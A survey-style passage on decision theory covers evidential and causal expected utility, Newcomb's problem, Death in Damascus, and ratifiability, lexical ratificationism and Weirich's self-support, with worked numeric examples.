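# Ratifiability and path-based decision rules when an agent's choice is predicted by others

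## Choices that are evidence of what others have predicted

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure how her options will turn out. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility, which means choosing the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by their probability. The rule becomes hard to apply when her choice is evidence about the things she is unsure of. Suppose a rival has predicted her move and prepared for it. When she settles on a move, she learns something about the rival's preparations, and this may make her prefer a different move.

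Richard Jeffrey called a decision ratifiable if the chosen act is still best given the probabilities the agent expects to have once she has decided. Some problems have no ratifiable option. Other philosophers, most notably Paul Weirich, have looked for less demanding rules, several of which depend on where repeated changes of mind would lead the agent. Stating any of these rules requires a measure of how good one option looks supposing the agent has chosen another.

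### Expected utility, evidential and causal

An option is an act the agent can choose at will. A state is a way the world may be that bears on how the options turn out, and exactly one of the states under consideration is actual. An option and a state together determine an outcome. The agent has a probability for each state, which measures how strongly she believes it is actual, and a utility for each outcome, which measures how much she wants it. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of the state that yields that outcome.

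The probabilities need care, because they have to depend on the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. Suppose a pass is worth 10 units of utility and the effort of studying reduces utility by 2. Not studying is then better by 2 in either state, but studying makes a pass more likely. If the chance of passing is 0.9 with study and 0.3 without, the expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, and that of not studying is 0.3 × 10 = 3.

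Jeffrey's way of making them depend on it was to use conditional probabilities. P(s | a) is the probability of state s given that the agent does a, and the *evidential* expected utility of a is

Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s),

where the sum runs over the states. This works for the student. It works less well where an act is a sign of a state and has no influence on it. People who see a therapist are more often anxious than people who do not, as Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, points out, so that going to a therapist is evidence of anxiety. It would be odd to stay away for that reason, since the visit does not cause the anxiety.

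Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, therefore replaced the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual, a statement of the form "if I were to do a, then s would obtain". They were developing a suggestion that Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter to David Lewis in 1972. Not every such statement has a clear truth value (would this coin have landed heads if I had tossed it?), and partly for that reason Brian Skyrms and Lewis built the causal information into the states instead. Let each K be a full enough description of the factors that lie outside the agent's influence. The *causal* expected utility of a is then

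EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(a, K),

with the same P(K) for every option, because nothing the agent does can alter K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts these formulations as equivalent in the cases that meet their background assumptions. In the problems below K is simply what somebody has predicted.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a problem in which the two formulas recommend different choices, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) describes a version with two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already predicted her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. The agent knows all this.

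| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is right nine times in ten whichever option the agent takes, and utility is measured in dollars, taking one box has an evidential expected utility of 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000. Taking both has 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000. With these sums of money, taking one box has the higher evidential expected utility whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

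The causal calculation instead favors taking both boxes. The prediction has already been made, so the agent's probability p that the million is there is the same for either choice. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of p. Taking both boxes therefore dominates, meaning it is better in every state. This argument avoids the student's mistake because the agent cannot affect which state is actual.

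Those who favour taking one box say that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists agree but reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, since anyone who finds the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. That dispute is unresolved, but Weirich and Harper define ratifiability with the causal formula, and the difficulty they discuss arises for people who already accept that formula.

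The same structure arises without a superhuman predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two isolated people each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If the two are psychological twins who know that they think alike, each one's cooperation is strong evidence that the other cooperates, but does not influence the other's choice.

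### Two ways of supposing an option

The two formulas correspond to two ways of considering an act. An agent can suppose that she has learned that she performs it, and adjust her other beliefs to fit. Or she can imagine performing it, keep fixed whatever the act would not influence, and ask what would follow. A pair of sentences due to Ernest Adams illustrates the difference. Almost anyone who knows that Kennedy was shot will accept "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, then someone else did." But to accept "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, then someone else would have," a person has to believe that a second gunman was waiting.

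Someone who *learns* that she is about to jump off a cliff might reasonably infer that she is wearing a parachute, since she is not the sort of person to jump without one. But while she is still deciding whether to jump, she should not assume that she would have a parachute if she jumped. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, learning that one takes a single box makes it likely that the million is there, but imagining that one does so doesn't change how likely it is.

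The second kind of supposition seems to be the right one for choosing. Gibbard and Harper start from the idea that a rational person weighing a major decision asks, of each act, what would happen if he performed it. But the first kind is still relevant. An agent who settles on an option knows that she has settled on it, and her beliefs about the prediction should take that into account. The plain causal formula uses the same information for every option, so it leaves out what each choice would reveal. Weirich (1986) makes this complaint in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, saying that the rule of maximising expected utility gives no guidance on using information about how an option's realisation would change that option's own expected utility.

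One can combine the two suppositions by taking them in order. First the agent supposes that she learns she chooses a, and revises her probabilities for the states accordingly. Then, with those revised probabilities in hand, she imagines doing b. The result is the causal expected utility of b given a:

EU(b | a) = Σ P(K | a) × U(b, K).

An agent can suppose a and imagine b without contradiction. For example, a diner who has ordered the fish, and sees from the waiter's face that this was a mistake, can judge that she would have done better with the soup. When a and b are the same option, the formula gives EU(a | a), the self-conditional expected utility of a. The agent has an *incentive to switch* from a to b when EU(b | a) is greater than EU(a | a).

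In Newcomb's problem, with the predictor again right nine times in ten, the four values are these.

| | Imagine one box | Imagine two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose one box chosen | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| Suppose two boxes chosen | 100,000 | 101,000 |

An agent who supposes that she will take one box has an incentive to switch, because taking both would bring her $1,000 more. She has no incentive to switch if she supposes that she will take both.

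The figures on the diagonal, 900,000 and 101,000, are the evidential expected utilities from before. Fusco, following a proof in Gibbard and Harper's paper, shows that this match holds in general. On their account of counterfactuals, if a is performed, then "if a were performed, s would obtain" is true exactly when s is true. So the probability of that counterfactual given a is P(s | a), and EU(a | a) equals the evidential expected utility of a. A rule that ranked options by their self-conditional expected utility would therefore be evidential decision theory, and would favour taking one box. To find an incentive, we instead compare two options along a row of the table, under the same supposition.

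Philosophers have questioned whether P(K | a) varies with a. Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent's beliefs and desires are the common cause of her choice and of the prediction. If she knows her own beliefs and desires, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. P(K | a) would then be the same for every a, and EU(b | a) would equal EU(b). Paul Horwich answered that she may know what she believes and wants without knowing the mechanism by which her beliefs and desires produce a choice. If a predictor understands that mechanism better than she does, her choice still gives her evidence about the prediction.

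Isaac Levi held that an agent who is deliberating has no probabilities for her own acts. If so, P(K | a), defined as P(K and a) divided by P(a), has no value. James Joyce disagrees and thinks a deliberator may sensibly have such probabilities, though one cannot measure them in the usual way by offering her bets, because a bet on what she will do gives her a new reason to do it. Joyce seems right at least that people often have a fair idea of what they are about to choose.

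### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who reconsiders settles on taking both boxes. Gibbard and Harper took from literature a case in which the agent never settles. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees by camel to Aleppo, but Death knocks at his door there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he already knew he was to find him in Aleppo a day later.

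Now suppose the man knows how Death works. Death filled in his appointment book weeks ago, using highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the entry for tomorrow names the city he is in tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and he regards his being in either city as strong evidence that the entry names that city. Survival has a value of 1 and death has a value of 0.

| | Entry: Damascus | Entry: Aleppo |
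|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1 |
| Go to Aleppo | 1 | 0 |

Neither option dominates. Suppose again that Death's predictions are right nine times in ten. If the man stays in Damascus, the entry is Damascus with probability 0.9, so EU(Damascus | Damascus) is 0.1 and EU(Aleppo | Damascus) is 0.9, and he has an incentive to go to Aleppo. If he goes, the entry is probably Aleppo, so EU(Aleppo | Aleppo) is 0.1 and EU(Damascus | Aleppo) is 0.9, and he has an incentive to stay.

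The plain causal formula gives him no more stable advice. If x is his probability that he will stay, his probability that the entry is Damascus is 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), or 0.1 + 0.8x. This is also the expected utility of going to Aleppo, while the expected utility of staying is 0.9 − 0.8x. Going to Aleppo is therefore better if x is above 0.5, and staying in Damascus is better if x is below 0.5. Armendt (2019) traces this reasoning in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. If the man believes the entry is Damascus, he favours Aleppo, but expecting to go to Aleppo makes an Aleppo entry more probable, which favours Damascus, and so on.

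The problem remains even when the two cities are not perfectly balanced. Reed Richter proposed versions in which travel lowers the man's utility. Suppose going to Aleppo lowers it by c. If the man supposes that he stays, he compares 0.9 − c for leaving with 0.1 for staying. He still has an incentive to leave unless c is at least 0.8, which is four fifths of the difference in utility between living and dying. If he instead supposes that he goes to Aleppo, the same deduction increases his incentive to return.

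One can stipulate, as Weirich has, that if the man used a coin or any similar device to choose between the two cities, Death would know of it and come for him wherever he was. His only serious choices are then the cities themselves.

### Matching Pennies

Death has already filled in his book and has no further decision to make, but in a game the predictor is another agent who also has a choice to make. In Matching Pennies, two players simultaneously show one side of a penny each. If the sides match, the first player takes both coins; if they differ, the second does. Neither player's choice influences the other's, but suppose that each is good at predicting the other and that both know it.

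In this example, the first player wants a match and thinks that his opponent foresees his choice nine times in ten. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If he supposes that he shows heads, he expects her to have foreseen it and to show tails. On that supposition, his expected utility from heads, EU(heads | heads), is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, while EU(tails | heads) is 0.8. If he supposes that he shows tails, heads has the higher expected utility by the same margin. His opponent has the same problem. If she supposes that she shows heads, she expects him to have foreseen it and to show heads too, so she would rather show tails. If she supposes that she shows tails, she would rather show heads.

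The two players cannot both be right about how well the other predicts, because each expects to lose nine rounds in ten and every round has a winner. However, one such outlook is enough to create the instability. In *Reasons and Incentives*, Weirich (1998) considers only the player who seeks a match. This player cannot randomise, for instance by flipping his penny, and knows that his opponent can anticipate his choice by replicating his reasoning. Any argument he finds for heads is one she can find too, so it gives him a reason to show tails. Here the foresight comes from shared rationality rather than from a book or a supernatural visitor. *Idealizations*, an earlier chapter of the same book, takes the agents in an ideal game to be rational, informed about the game and prescient, meaning that they can correctly foresee one another's choices.

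The man must be in one city or the other when Death comes, and the player must show one side of his penny. Delaying the decision does not help, because a man who stays in Damascus out of indecision is still in Damascus. Whatever either of them chooses, he then has an incentive to switch. If a rational choice must be free of such incentives, both will act irrationally whatever they do, even if nothing is wrong with their beliefs or desires. If it need not be, there must be a reason to disregard the incentive in Damascus that would not equally excuse the agent in Newcomb's problem who supposes that she takes one box, sees that taking two would bring her $1,000 more, and takes one anyway.

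## Ratifiability and its limits

Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability, the requirement that a rational choice leave no incentive to switch, in the 1983 second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. Jeffrey was an evidential decision theorist, but Newcomb's problem had convinced him that the option with the highest evidential expected utility is not always the one to choose. He wanted to exclude the mistaken choices without making causation part of his theory. Weirich and Harper later restated the idea in causal terms, and the two versions can give different results.

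### Deciding on an act and performing it

For Jeffrey, a decision is ratifiable if it is a decision to perform the act that comes out best by the probabilities the agent thinks she would have once she had finally decided on that act. The decision and the act are separate events. Let D(a) be the final decision to perform a. The agent supposes D(a), and then works out the evidential expected utility of performing each option b:

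Σ P(s | D(a) and b) × U(b, s).

Her decision to perform a is ratifiable if no other option does better than a in this calculation.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right nine times in ten, an agent who decides on one box should assign a probability of 0.9 to the million being there. The predictor was trying to foresee her decision, so if an accident made her take both boxes instead, it would reveal nothing more about the prediction, and the probability would stay at 0.9. Carrying out her decision is then worth 900,000 and taking both boxes is worth 901,000, so her decision is not ratifiable. If she decides on both boxes, carrying out that decision is worth 101,000 and taking one box is worth 100,000, so this decision is ratifiable. Jeffrey's evidential formula thus gives the causal theorist's answer, which is to take both boxes.

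The calculation requires some chance that the agent decides on one box but takes both. If she is certain to carry out whatever she decides, that combination has probability zero. Probabilities conditional on it are then undefined, so she cannot compare her decision with the alternative. Jeffrey's agent must therefore allow some chance, however small, that she will not carry out her decision.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, finds the same gap in any evidential comparison made once the agent is certain of her act. Her chosen act still has an evidential expected utility, but its rivals do not, because they now have probability zero. Skyrms uses a problem he calls the Nice Demon to show that the values the rivals had just before she became certain cannot, in general, fill the gap. A demon predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and, if she does as predicted,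 rewards her with 1 for the first act or 2 for the second. She is certain that the demon is right. While she is at all unsure what she will do, the evidential expected utilities of the acts are 1 and 2. But if she settles on the first act, she becomes certain that the demon has predicted it, and the second act would then bring her nothing. So as she nears certainty that she will choose the first act, the evidential values still favour the second, while the causal values favour the first.

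Allowing for slips gives the conditional probabilities a value, but not always the one Jeffrey wanted. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor foresees slips as well as decisions, and is right nine times in ten about what the agent does, even when she does something she had decided against. If she decides on one box but then takes both, the opaque box is probably empty. The expected value of doing so is only 101,000, compared with 900,000 for taking one box as she decided, so one-boxing passes Jeffrey's test and two-boxing fails it. Jeffrey's book reports a similar case from Bas van Fraassen, a Prisoner's Dilemma played between clones who may slip alike as well as decide alike.

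The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jeffrey conceded in 2004 that ratification does not bring evidential decision theory into line with causal decision theory in every case. It also reports James Joyce's objection that, even if it did, the motive for ratification is already causal, so a theory that adopts it is no longer purely evidential. An agent who has decided on one box has excellent news by evidential standards. She has reason to care that taking both boxes would have paid $1,000 more only if she thinks the contents are fixed whatever she does, which is a judgement about causes. Skyrms adds that Jeffrey's theory can use ratifiability only after someone has sorted propositions into acts and states that the acts do not influence. Anyone who has done that could simply maximise causal expected utility.

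Ellery Eells tried another way to reach the verdicts of causal decision theory. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) sets out one version of his argument, in which a fully rational agent calculates evidential expected utilities, inclines tentatively towards a decision, and recalculates in light of that inclination. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) examines Simon Huttegger's later form of this approach and concludes that it needs more questionable assumptions in Death in Damascus than in Newcomb's problem.

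### The causal definition

Weirich in 1985 and Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, dropped the separate decision and used the causal formula. In the notation of the previous section, an option a is ratifiable if and only if

EU(a | a) ≥ EU(b | a) for every option b.

The agent supposes a and only imagines b, so she never has to find the probability of a state given that she chooses a but does b. The definition therefore applies even to an agent who is certain to do what she decides, and it requires only that she give some probability to choosing a. Skyrms uses an equivalent definition and considers it the only formal one that makes sense once we distinguish acts from states. Wlodek Rabinowicz called the same property stability, and the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced it independently in 1987.

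This definition evaluates an option, not the decision to take it, and the two can differ in value. Driving through a flooded stretch of road may have high expected utility because the driver who gets through saves time, but *deciding* to drive through it may have low expected utility because the water may be deep enough to swamp the car. Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?* makes a similar point about the man in Damascus. If he decides to go to Aleppo, he has to hire a horse and pack, and he may not arrive. Schwarz infers that an agent's options are, strictly speaking, her possible decisions. An option is something the agent can choose at will, and arriving in Aleppo may not be. One can accept this and keep the causal definition by letting a and b stand for decisions.

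In Newcomb's problem, the definition gives the same result as Jeffrey's calculation does when slips carry no information. Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 whichever option the agent supposes she chooses and however accurate the predictor is, so it is the only ratifiable option.

In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable if Death predicts the man's choice with any accuracy above one half, because deciding on either one gives him an incentive to switch to the other. Tossing a coin would be ratifiable if Death did not foresee the outcome, but the man can only choose between the two cities.

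### The argument for requiring a ratifiable option

Harper proposes that an agent who has ratifiable options choose the one among them with the highest plain causal expected utility. He admits that this is radical, since the agent must pass over the option with the highest expected utility overall if it is unratifiable. His reason is that committing to an unratifiable option gives her evidence that the commitment is irrational.

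The argument is that a rational choice maximises expected utility given the beliefs the agent has when she makes it. An agent who makes a choice knows what she is choosing, so her beliefs at that moment reflect the choice. Her choice is therefore rational only if it maximises expected utility on the supposition that she makes it.

Whether an agent's beliefs reflect her choice in time depends partly on how idealised she is. Someone who takes time to think may choose by the beliefs she held a moment ago and realise only afterwards what her choice revealed. Weirich's *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* removes this delay by assuming that thought is instantaneous. Skyrms gets a similar result for an agent who deliberates gradually and becomes certain of her act only at the end. Supposing that she does the act then does not change her beliefs, because she is already certain of it, so EU(b | a) equals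 EU(b) for every b. An act that is unratifiable at that point therefore fails to maximise expected utility at that point. Skyrms also proves that if the act she ends up choosing has stayed ratifiable for some final stretch of deliberation, and her conditional probabilities have changed continuously, it maximises expected utility when she acts. This part of the argument therefore seems sound for ideal agents.

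A second proof in Skyrms's paper may look like further support. It assumes that the agent is about to receive some information, perhaps just by sitting and thinking, and knows that she will then maximise expected utility. It also assumes that she knows which act she will choose for each thing she might learn. Skyrms shows that she is then certain in advance that she will choose an act that is ratifiable now. So in Newcomb's problem, she must already be certain that she will take both boxes.

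However, the proof does not show that unratifiable choices are irrational, because in some problems nobody could have the self-knowledge it assumes. Skyrms's example is the Mean Demon, who predicts the agent's act and punishes her only if the prediction is correct, with a loss of 50 for the first act and 100 for the second. Neither act is ratifiable, so she cannot know both that she will maximise expected utility and how she will break ties. If she does not know how she will break ties, she can still know that she will maximise, but only if she assigns probability 2/3 to choosing the first act and 1/3 to choosing the second. The acts then have equal expected utility, so she knows that she will maximise simply because either act would do so. An agent with any other probabilities may still maximise expected utility by her current beliefs, but she cannot be sure beforehand that she will.

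The argument's more doubtful claim is that a rational choice always maximises expected utility given the beliefs the agent would have on making it. No choice does so in Death in Damascus. Harper regards such cases as pathological and accepts that causal decision theory makes no recommendation in them. Weirich replies that some choices in these cases are intuitively rational and that a comprehensive rule ought to recommend them. When an agent supposes she has chosen an unratifiable option, another option looks better. Weirich thinks the first can still be rational if the second is unratifiable too. Skyrms suggests that a deliberator who sees that she has no ratifiable option may as well ignore ratifiability and take the option with the highest current expected utility, even if she expects to regret it.

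Schwarz defends the strict standard with a variant of Death in Damascus. An agent can open either a black box or a white one. If an almost perfect predictor predicted that she would open the black box, the black box holds two dollars and the white box holds a million. If the predictor predicted that she would open the white box, the white box holds one dollar and the black box holds a thousand. Evidential decision theory recommends the black box, since two dollars is better than one. But as the agent reaches for the black box, she is justifiably almost certain that the white one holds a million. An adviser who had looked inside both would tell her to open the white box. Schwarz thinks that opening the black box anyway is just as irrational as taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and that deciding on the white box is also irrational. He concludes that the agent ought to remain undecided.

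This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to excuse the man in Damascus without excusing the one-boxer, since both can see a better option when they choose. But the cases differ in what happens if the agent switches. A one-boxer who switches has no reason to switch back, whereas the agent with the black box who switches expects one dollar instead of two and can again see a better option. And if she must open one of the boxes, staying undecided does not tell her which. If rationality always permits some option, then it is too strong to claim that a rational choice always maximises expected utility on the supposition that it is made. Harper's argument then fails where no option is ratifiable, though it might still hold where one is.

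### When the only ratifiable option is a poor one

The following problem tests that remaining possibility. An agent has three options, A, B and C, and a perfect predictor has foreseen her choice. Her payoff depends on her choice and the prediction.

| | Predicted: A | Predicted: B | Predicted: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Choose B | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Choose C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Because the predictor is perfect, an agent who supposes that she chooses A is certain that the first column is actual. EU(A | A) is then 9, EU(B | A) is 10 and EU(C | A) is 0, so she has an incentive to switch to B. If she supposes that she chooses B, she has an incentive to switch to A. If she supposes that she chooses C, staying with C is worth 1 and either alternative is worth 0. So only C is ratifiable. A rule that she must choose a ratifiable option whenever there is one requires her to choose C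 and receive 1, although she would receive 9 if she chose A or B.

The example also does not depend on a perfect predictor. If the predictor is right with probability q and its errors are split equally between the other two predictions, then EU(C | C) is q, and EU(A | C) and EU(B | C) are each 9.5(1 − q). C remains ratifiable if q is at least 9.5/10.5, or about 90.5 per cent.

Skyrms devised an earlier problem of this kind in 1984, with three shells. If the predictor foresees that the agent will pick the first shell, it puts ten cents there and nothing elsewhere. If it foresees the second, it puts $10 under the second and $100 under the third. If it foresees the third, it puts $20 under the third and $200 under the second. Only the first shell is ratifiable. Harper calculates that the first shell is guaranteed to have the highest plain expected utility only if the agent's probability that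 the predictor foresaw it is above 0.9986. Weirich considers the third shell the rational choice, although it is unratifiable. Schwarz gets a similar case by letting his agent leave both boxes shut and collect one cent. If the predictor leaves the boxes empty when it foresees this, leaving them shut is the only ratifiable option, though the agent is sure of at least a dollar if she opens a box.

A causal decision theorist should not argue against C on the ground that people who choose A or B receive 9, while people who choose C receive 1. That argument compares self-conditional expected utilities, and by the same comparison she should take one box in Newcomb's problem. The plain causal formula gives her a better argument. If she thinks predictions of A and B are equally likely, C has the highest expected utility only if she is already more than about 90.5 per cent sure that the predictor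 foresaw C. She can also argue from incentives. An agent who supposes that she will choose A or B has no incentive to choose C instead, whereas an agent who supposes that she will take one box in Newcomb's problem has an incentive to take both.

### Egan's Three-Option Smoking Lesion

Andy Egan's 2007 paper *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* presents a case with the same pattern of incentives, the Three-Option Smoking Lesion, based on an idea from Anil Gupta. A person may smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. Most cigar smokers have a medical condition that would make them better off with cigarettes and much worse off if they did not smoke. Most cigarette smokers would be better off with cigars and also much worse off if they did not smoke. Non-smokers do best by not smoking. Not smoking is therefore the only ratifiable option. Egan thinks this is the wrong recommendation,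 at least for someone inclined to smoke, because such a person can be sure only that she should not refrain from smoking.

The description compares what each of the three groups gets with what it would get by doing something else, but unlike the table, it does not compare smokers with non-smokers. Suppose we add 20 to every payoff in the column for a prediction of C. The incentives stay the same, because each one compares payoffs within a column. But C now yields 21 when chosen, while A and B still yield 9, and there seems to be nothing wrong with choosing C. So for Egan's case to show that the only ratifiable option can be a poor one, we have to assume that non-smokers fare badly compared with smokers.

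*Problems for Decision Theories* (2008), a blog post on Egan's paper, defends the ratificationist verdict. It argues that the evidence of the person's condition must be her final decision, because if it were her inclination, she could avoid the problem by noticing that she was drawn to cigars and buying cigarettes. In that case, someone who decides not to smoke on ratificationist grounds has strong evidence that she lacks the smokers' conditions, so not smoking probably is best for her. Egan responded that a decision theory should also apply to other people's choices. It would be bizarre to tell a cigar smoker that she should not have smoked, when her choice shows that not smoking would probably have harmed her.

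The post accepts that nobody can advise her from outside until she has chosen, but holds that the first-person advice is still correct. This seems to concede too much. Once someone has chosen A in the three-option problem, an observer can say that B would have brought her 10, but not that C would have been better than A, because C would have brought her nothing. Under a rule that requires C, she is at fault for passing up an option that was worse by any evidence she or the observer has. The defence does support the weaker claim that a person who chooses C has made no mistake by her own lights. Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, treats it as a platitude that an agent may always choose what she knows to be her best option. If he is right, C is permissible in the three-option problem even though it yields only 1, and the ratificationist's error is to make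 it compulsory.

### Preferring ratifiable options only where some exist

Egan also considered lexical ratificationism but later rejected it because of Gupta's case. Under this rule, an agent with ratifiable options should choose whichever of them has the highest evidential expected utility. If she has none, she should choose by evidential expected utility among all her options. The rule is "lexical" because ratifiability comes first, as the first letter of a word does in dictionary order, and no difference in expected utility can outweigh it.

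Unlike Harper's rule, lexical ratificationism gives an answer in Death in Damascus. Harper describes a version in which meeting Death has utility −100, a reprieve has utility 0, and staying in Damascus adds 5 because the man can visit his mother. If Death's foresight is nearly perfect, staying has an evidential expected utility of about −95 and leaving has about −100. Under lexical ratificationism, the man should stay, and the agent in Egan's Psychopath Button should not press. The two rules also differ when several options are ratifiable, as both acts are in the Nice Demon problem. An agent who starts out 90 per cent sure that the demon has predicted the first act will choose that act by Harper's rule and receive 1, whereas lexical ratificationism lets her choose the second act and receive 2. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* objects that the probabilities Harper uses are out of date by the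 time the agent has decided.

It does not solve the three-option problem, where a ratifiable option exists and the rule requires the agent to choose it. The switch between the two parts of the rule is also abrupt. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, C is not ratifiable, and the agent may choose A or B, each with a self-conditional expected utility of 8.6. At 91 per cent, C becomes ratifiable and she must choose it, with a self-conditional expected utility of 0.91, even though neither A nor B has become any worse. Removing C would also allow her to choose A or B, so the mere availability of an option with very low expected utility rules out two much better ones.

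The evidential fallback causes its own trouble for anyone who thinks the agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes. Suppose she can take them with her left or right hand, and a perfect predictor has also foreseen which hand she would use. If it foresaw her taking both, it arranged for her to get an extra dollar for using the other hand.

| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: both, left hand | Predicted: both, right hand |
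|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Both, left hand | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,001 |
| Both, right hand | $1,001,000 | $1,001 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes with either hand is better than taking one, whatever the prediction. But neither way of taking both is ratifiable, because each gives her an incentive to use the other hand. One-boxing is not ratifiable either, so lexical ratificationism falls back on evidential expected utility, under which she should take one box. The extra dollar therefore reverses the theory's verdict on Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rhys Borchert and Jack Spencer argued more generally in 2024 that solutions to unstable problems are hard to reconcile with two-boxing.

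### Readmitting some unratifiable options

Egan concluded that Gupta's case defeats ratificationism of every kind. Johan Gustafsson disagreed, and in 2011 he proposed a new version that he said gives the intuitively right recommendation in all of Egan's cases, including the one with three options. To give that recommendation in the three-option case, a theory must let the agent smoke cigars or cigarettes even though not smoking is ratifiable. It therefore can't automatically give ratifiable options priority, and it loses the support of Harper's argument, since the cigar smoker can still see that cigarettes would probably be better for her. If the theory also requires her to smoke, it conflicts with Spencer's platitude as well, because a person who doesn't smoke may know that not smoking is best.

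Any such theory also needs a way to readmit A and B in the three-option problem without readmitting one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. A rule that readmits an unratifiable option if its self-conditional expected utility is at least as high as that of every ratifiable option would readmit one-boxing along with A and B. A and B each have a self-conditional expected utility of 9, compared with 1 for C, and one-boxing has 900,000, compared with 101,000 for two-boxing.

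A more careful test would compare the options under a single supposition, and exclude an unratifiable option only if it gives the agent an incentive to switch to a ratifiable one. One-boxing is still excluded, because it gives an incentive to take both boxes. A and B are now allowed, because neither gives an incentive to choose C. But in the problem with the two hands, there is no ratifiable option to switch to, so the test excludes nothing and one-boxing is acceptable again. The test depends only on whether the next option is ratifiable, not on where the agent could go from there. If she starts with one box, she has an incentive to take both boxes with one hand or the other. Her incentives then move her back and forth between the hands, but never back to one box.

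## Self-support and paths of incentives

Unlike the one-boxer, the man in Damascus has incentives that lead him back to where he started. Paul Weirich's theory of self-support gives a reason to treat the two differently. On this theory, a choice may be rational even though it leaves an incentive to switch, if following that incentive would be futile.

### From rational choice to futile incentives

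Weirich (1998), in the *Preface* to his book *Equilibrium and Rationality*, lists the assumptions whose consequences the book works out. Two of them apply to any agent, whether or not she is playing a game:

1. An agent has a rational choice in every decision problem.
2. A rational choice is self-supporting.

A later chapter, *Strategic Equilibrium* (1998), defines an option as self-supporting if and only if, supposing the agent takes it, she has no sufficient reason to switch from it. The two assumptions together imply that every decision problem has a self-supporting option.

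Weirich applies this to Matching Pennies, where the player who wants a match cannot randomise and knows that his opponent can foresee his choice. Each option gives him an incentive to switch to the other. If every incentive were a sufficient reason to switch, neither option would be self-supporting. The second assumption would then imply that neither is rational, which contradicts the first assumption. So an incentive to switch is not always a sufficient reason to switch.

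Weirich also has a shorter argument for this. He thinks the player's reason for showing tails instead of heads is obviously insufficient, because there is a similar reason for showing heads instead of tails. But this would not persuade someone who believes in dilemmas of rationality, problems in which every option is irrational. Such a person can say that both reasons are sufficient and that the player acts irrationally whatever he does, and only the first assumption rules this out.

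Neither argument explains what is wrong with the incentive. Weirich argues that following it would be futile for cognitive rather than causal reasons. Nothing causal prevents the player from succeeding, since he would match his opponent by showing tails if she is showing tails. But he prefers tails only because he believes that he will show heads and that she has foreseen it. Once he settles on tails, he loses that reason and gains an equally good one for preferring heads. For Weirich, pursuing an incentive is cognitively futile if doing so would always leave the agent with an incentive to pursue.

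This kind of futility differs from disappointment. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who switches from one box to both hopes for 901,000, but once she settles on both she expects only 101,000. She is as disappointed as the player with the pennies, but she has no further incentive to switch, so her original incentive was not futile and she cannot use Weirich's excuse for disregarding it.

### Doubts about the two assumptions

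Weirich assumes that there are no dilemmas of rationality, but some philosophers disagree. Schwarz, for instance, concludes that an agent facing the black and white boxes ought to remain undecided. One reason to accept Weirich's assumption is that the man in Damascus may have made no mistake in his beliefs or desires, so it would be strange if he could not avoid acting irrationally.

Even someone who accepts dilemmas can use a weaker standard than ratifiability. Suppose the man in Damascus could also drink a poison that would certainly kill him, more painfully than Death would. None of his three options is ratifiable, but drinking the poison is clearly worse than travelling or staying. He needs to know this, and a theory that only classes all three options as irrational leaves it out.

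The second assumption is open to a more basic objection. In 1985, Wlodek Rabinowicz, who calls ratifiability "stability", held that an option's stability should at least carry some weight. By 1988 he thought that stability is in a sense irrelevant and gives the agent no reason for or against an option. In *Stable and Retrievable Options* (1989), he adds that an agent who heeds any demand for stability engages in a form of "wishful acting", and that all such demands conflict with a condition he calls indifference, under which two options are equally worthy of choice if they would lead to the same outcome in every state.

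The following case illustrates the conflict. An agent can press a left button, press a right button or pull a lever, and a perfect predictor has foreseen her choice.

| | Predicted: left | Predicted: right | Predicted: lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Press right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull lever | 0 | 1 | 1 |

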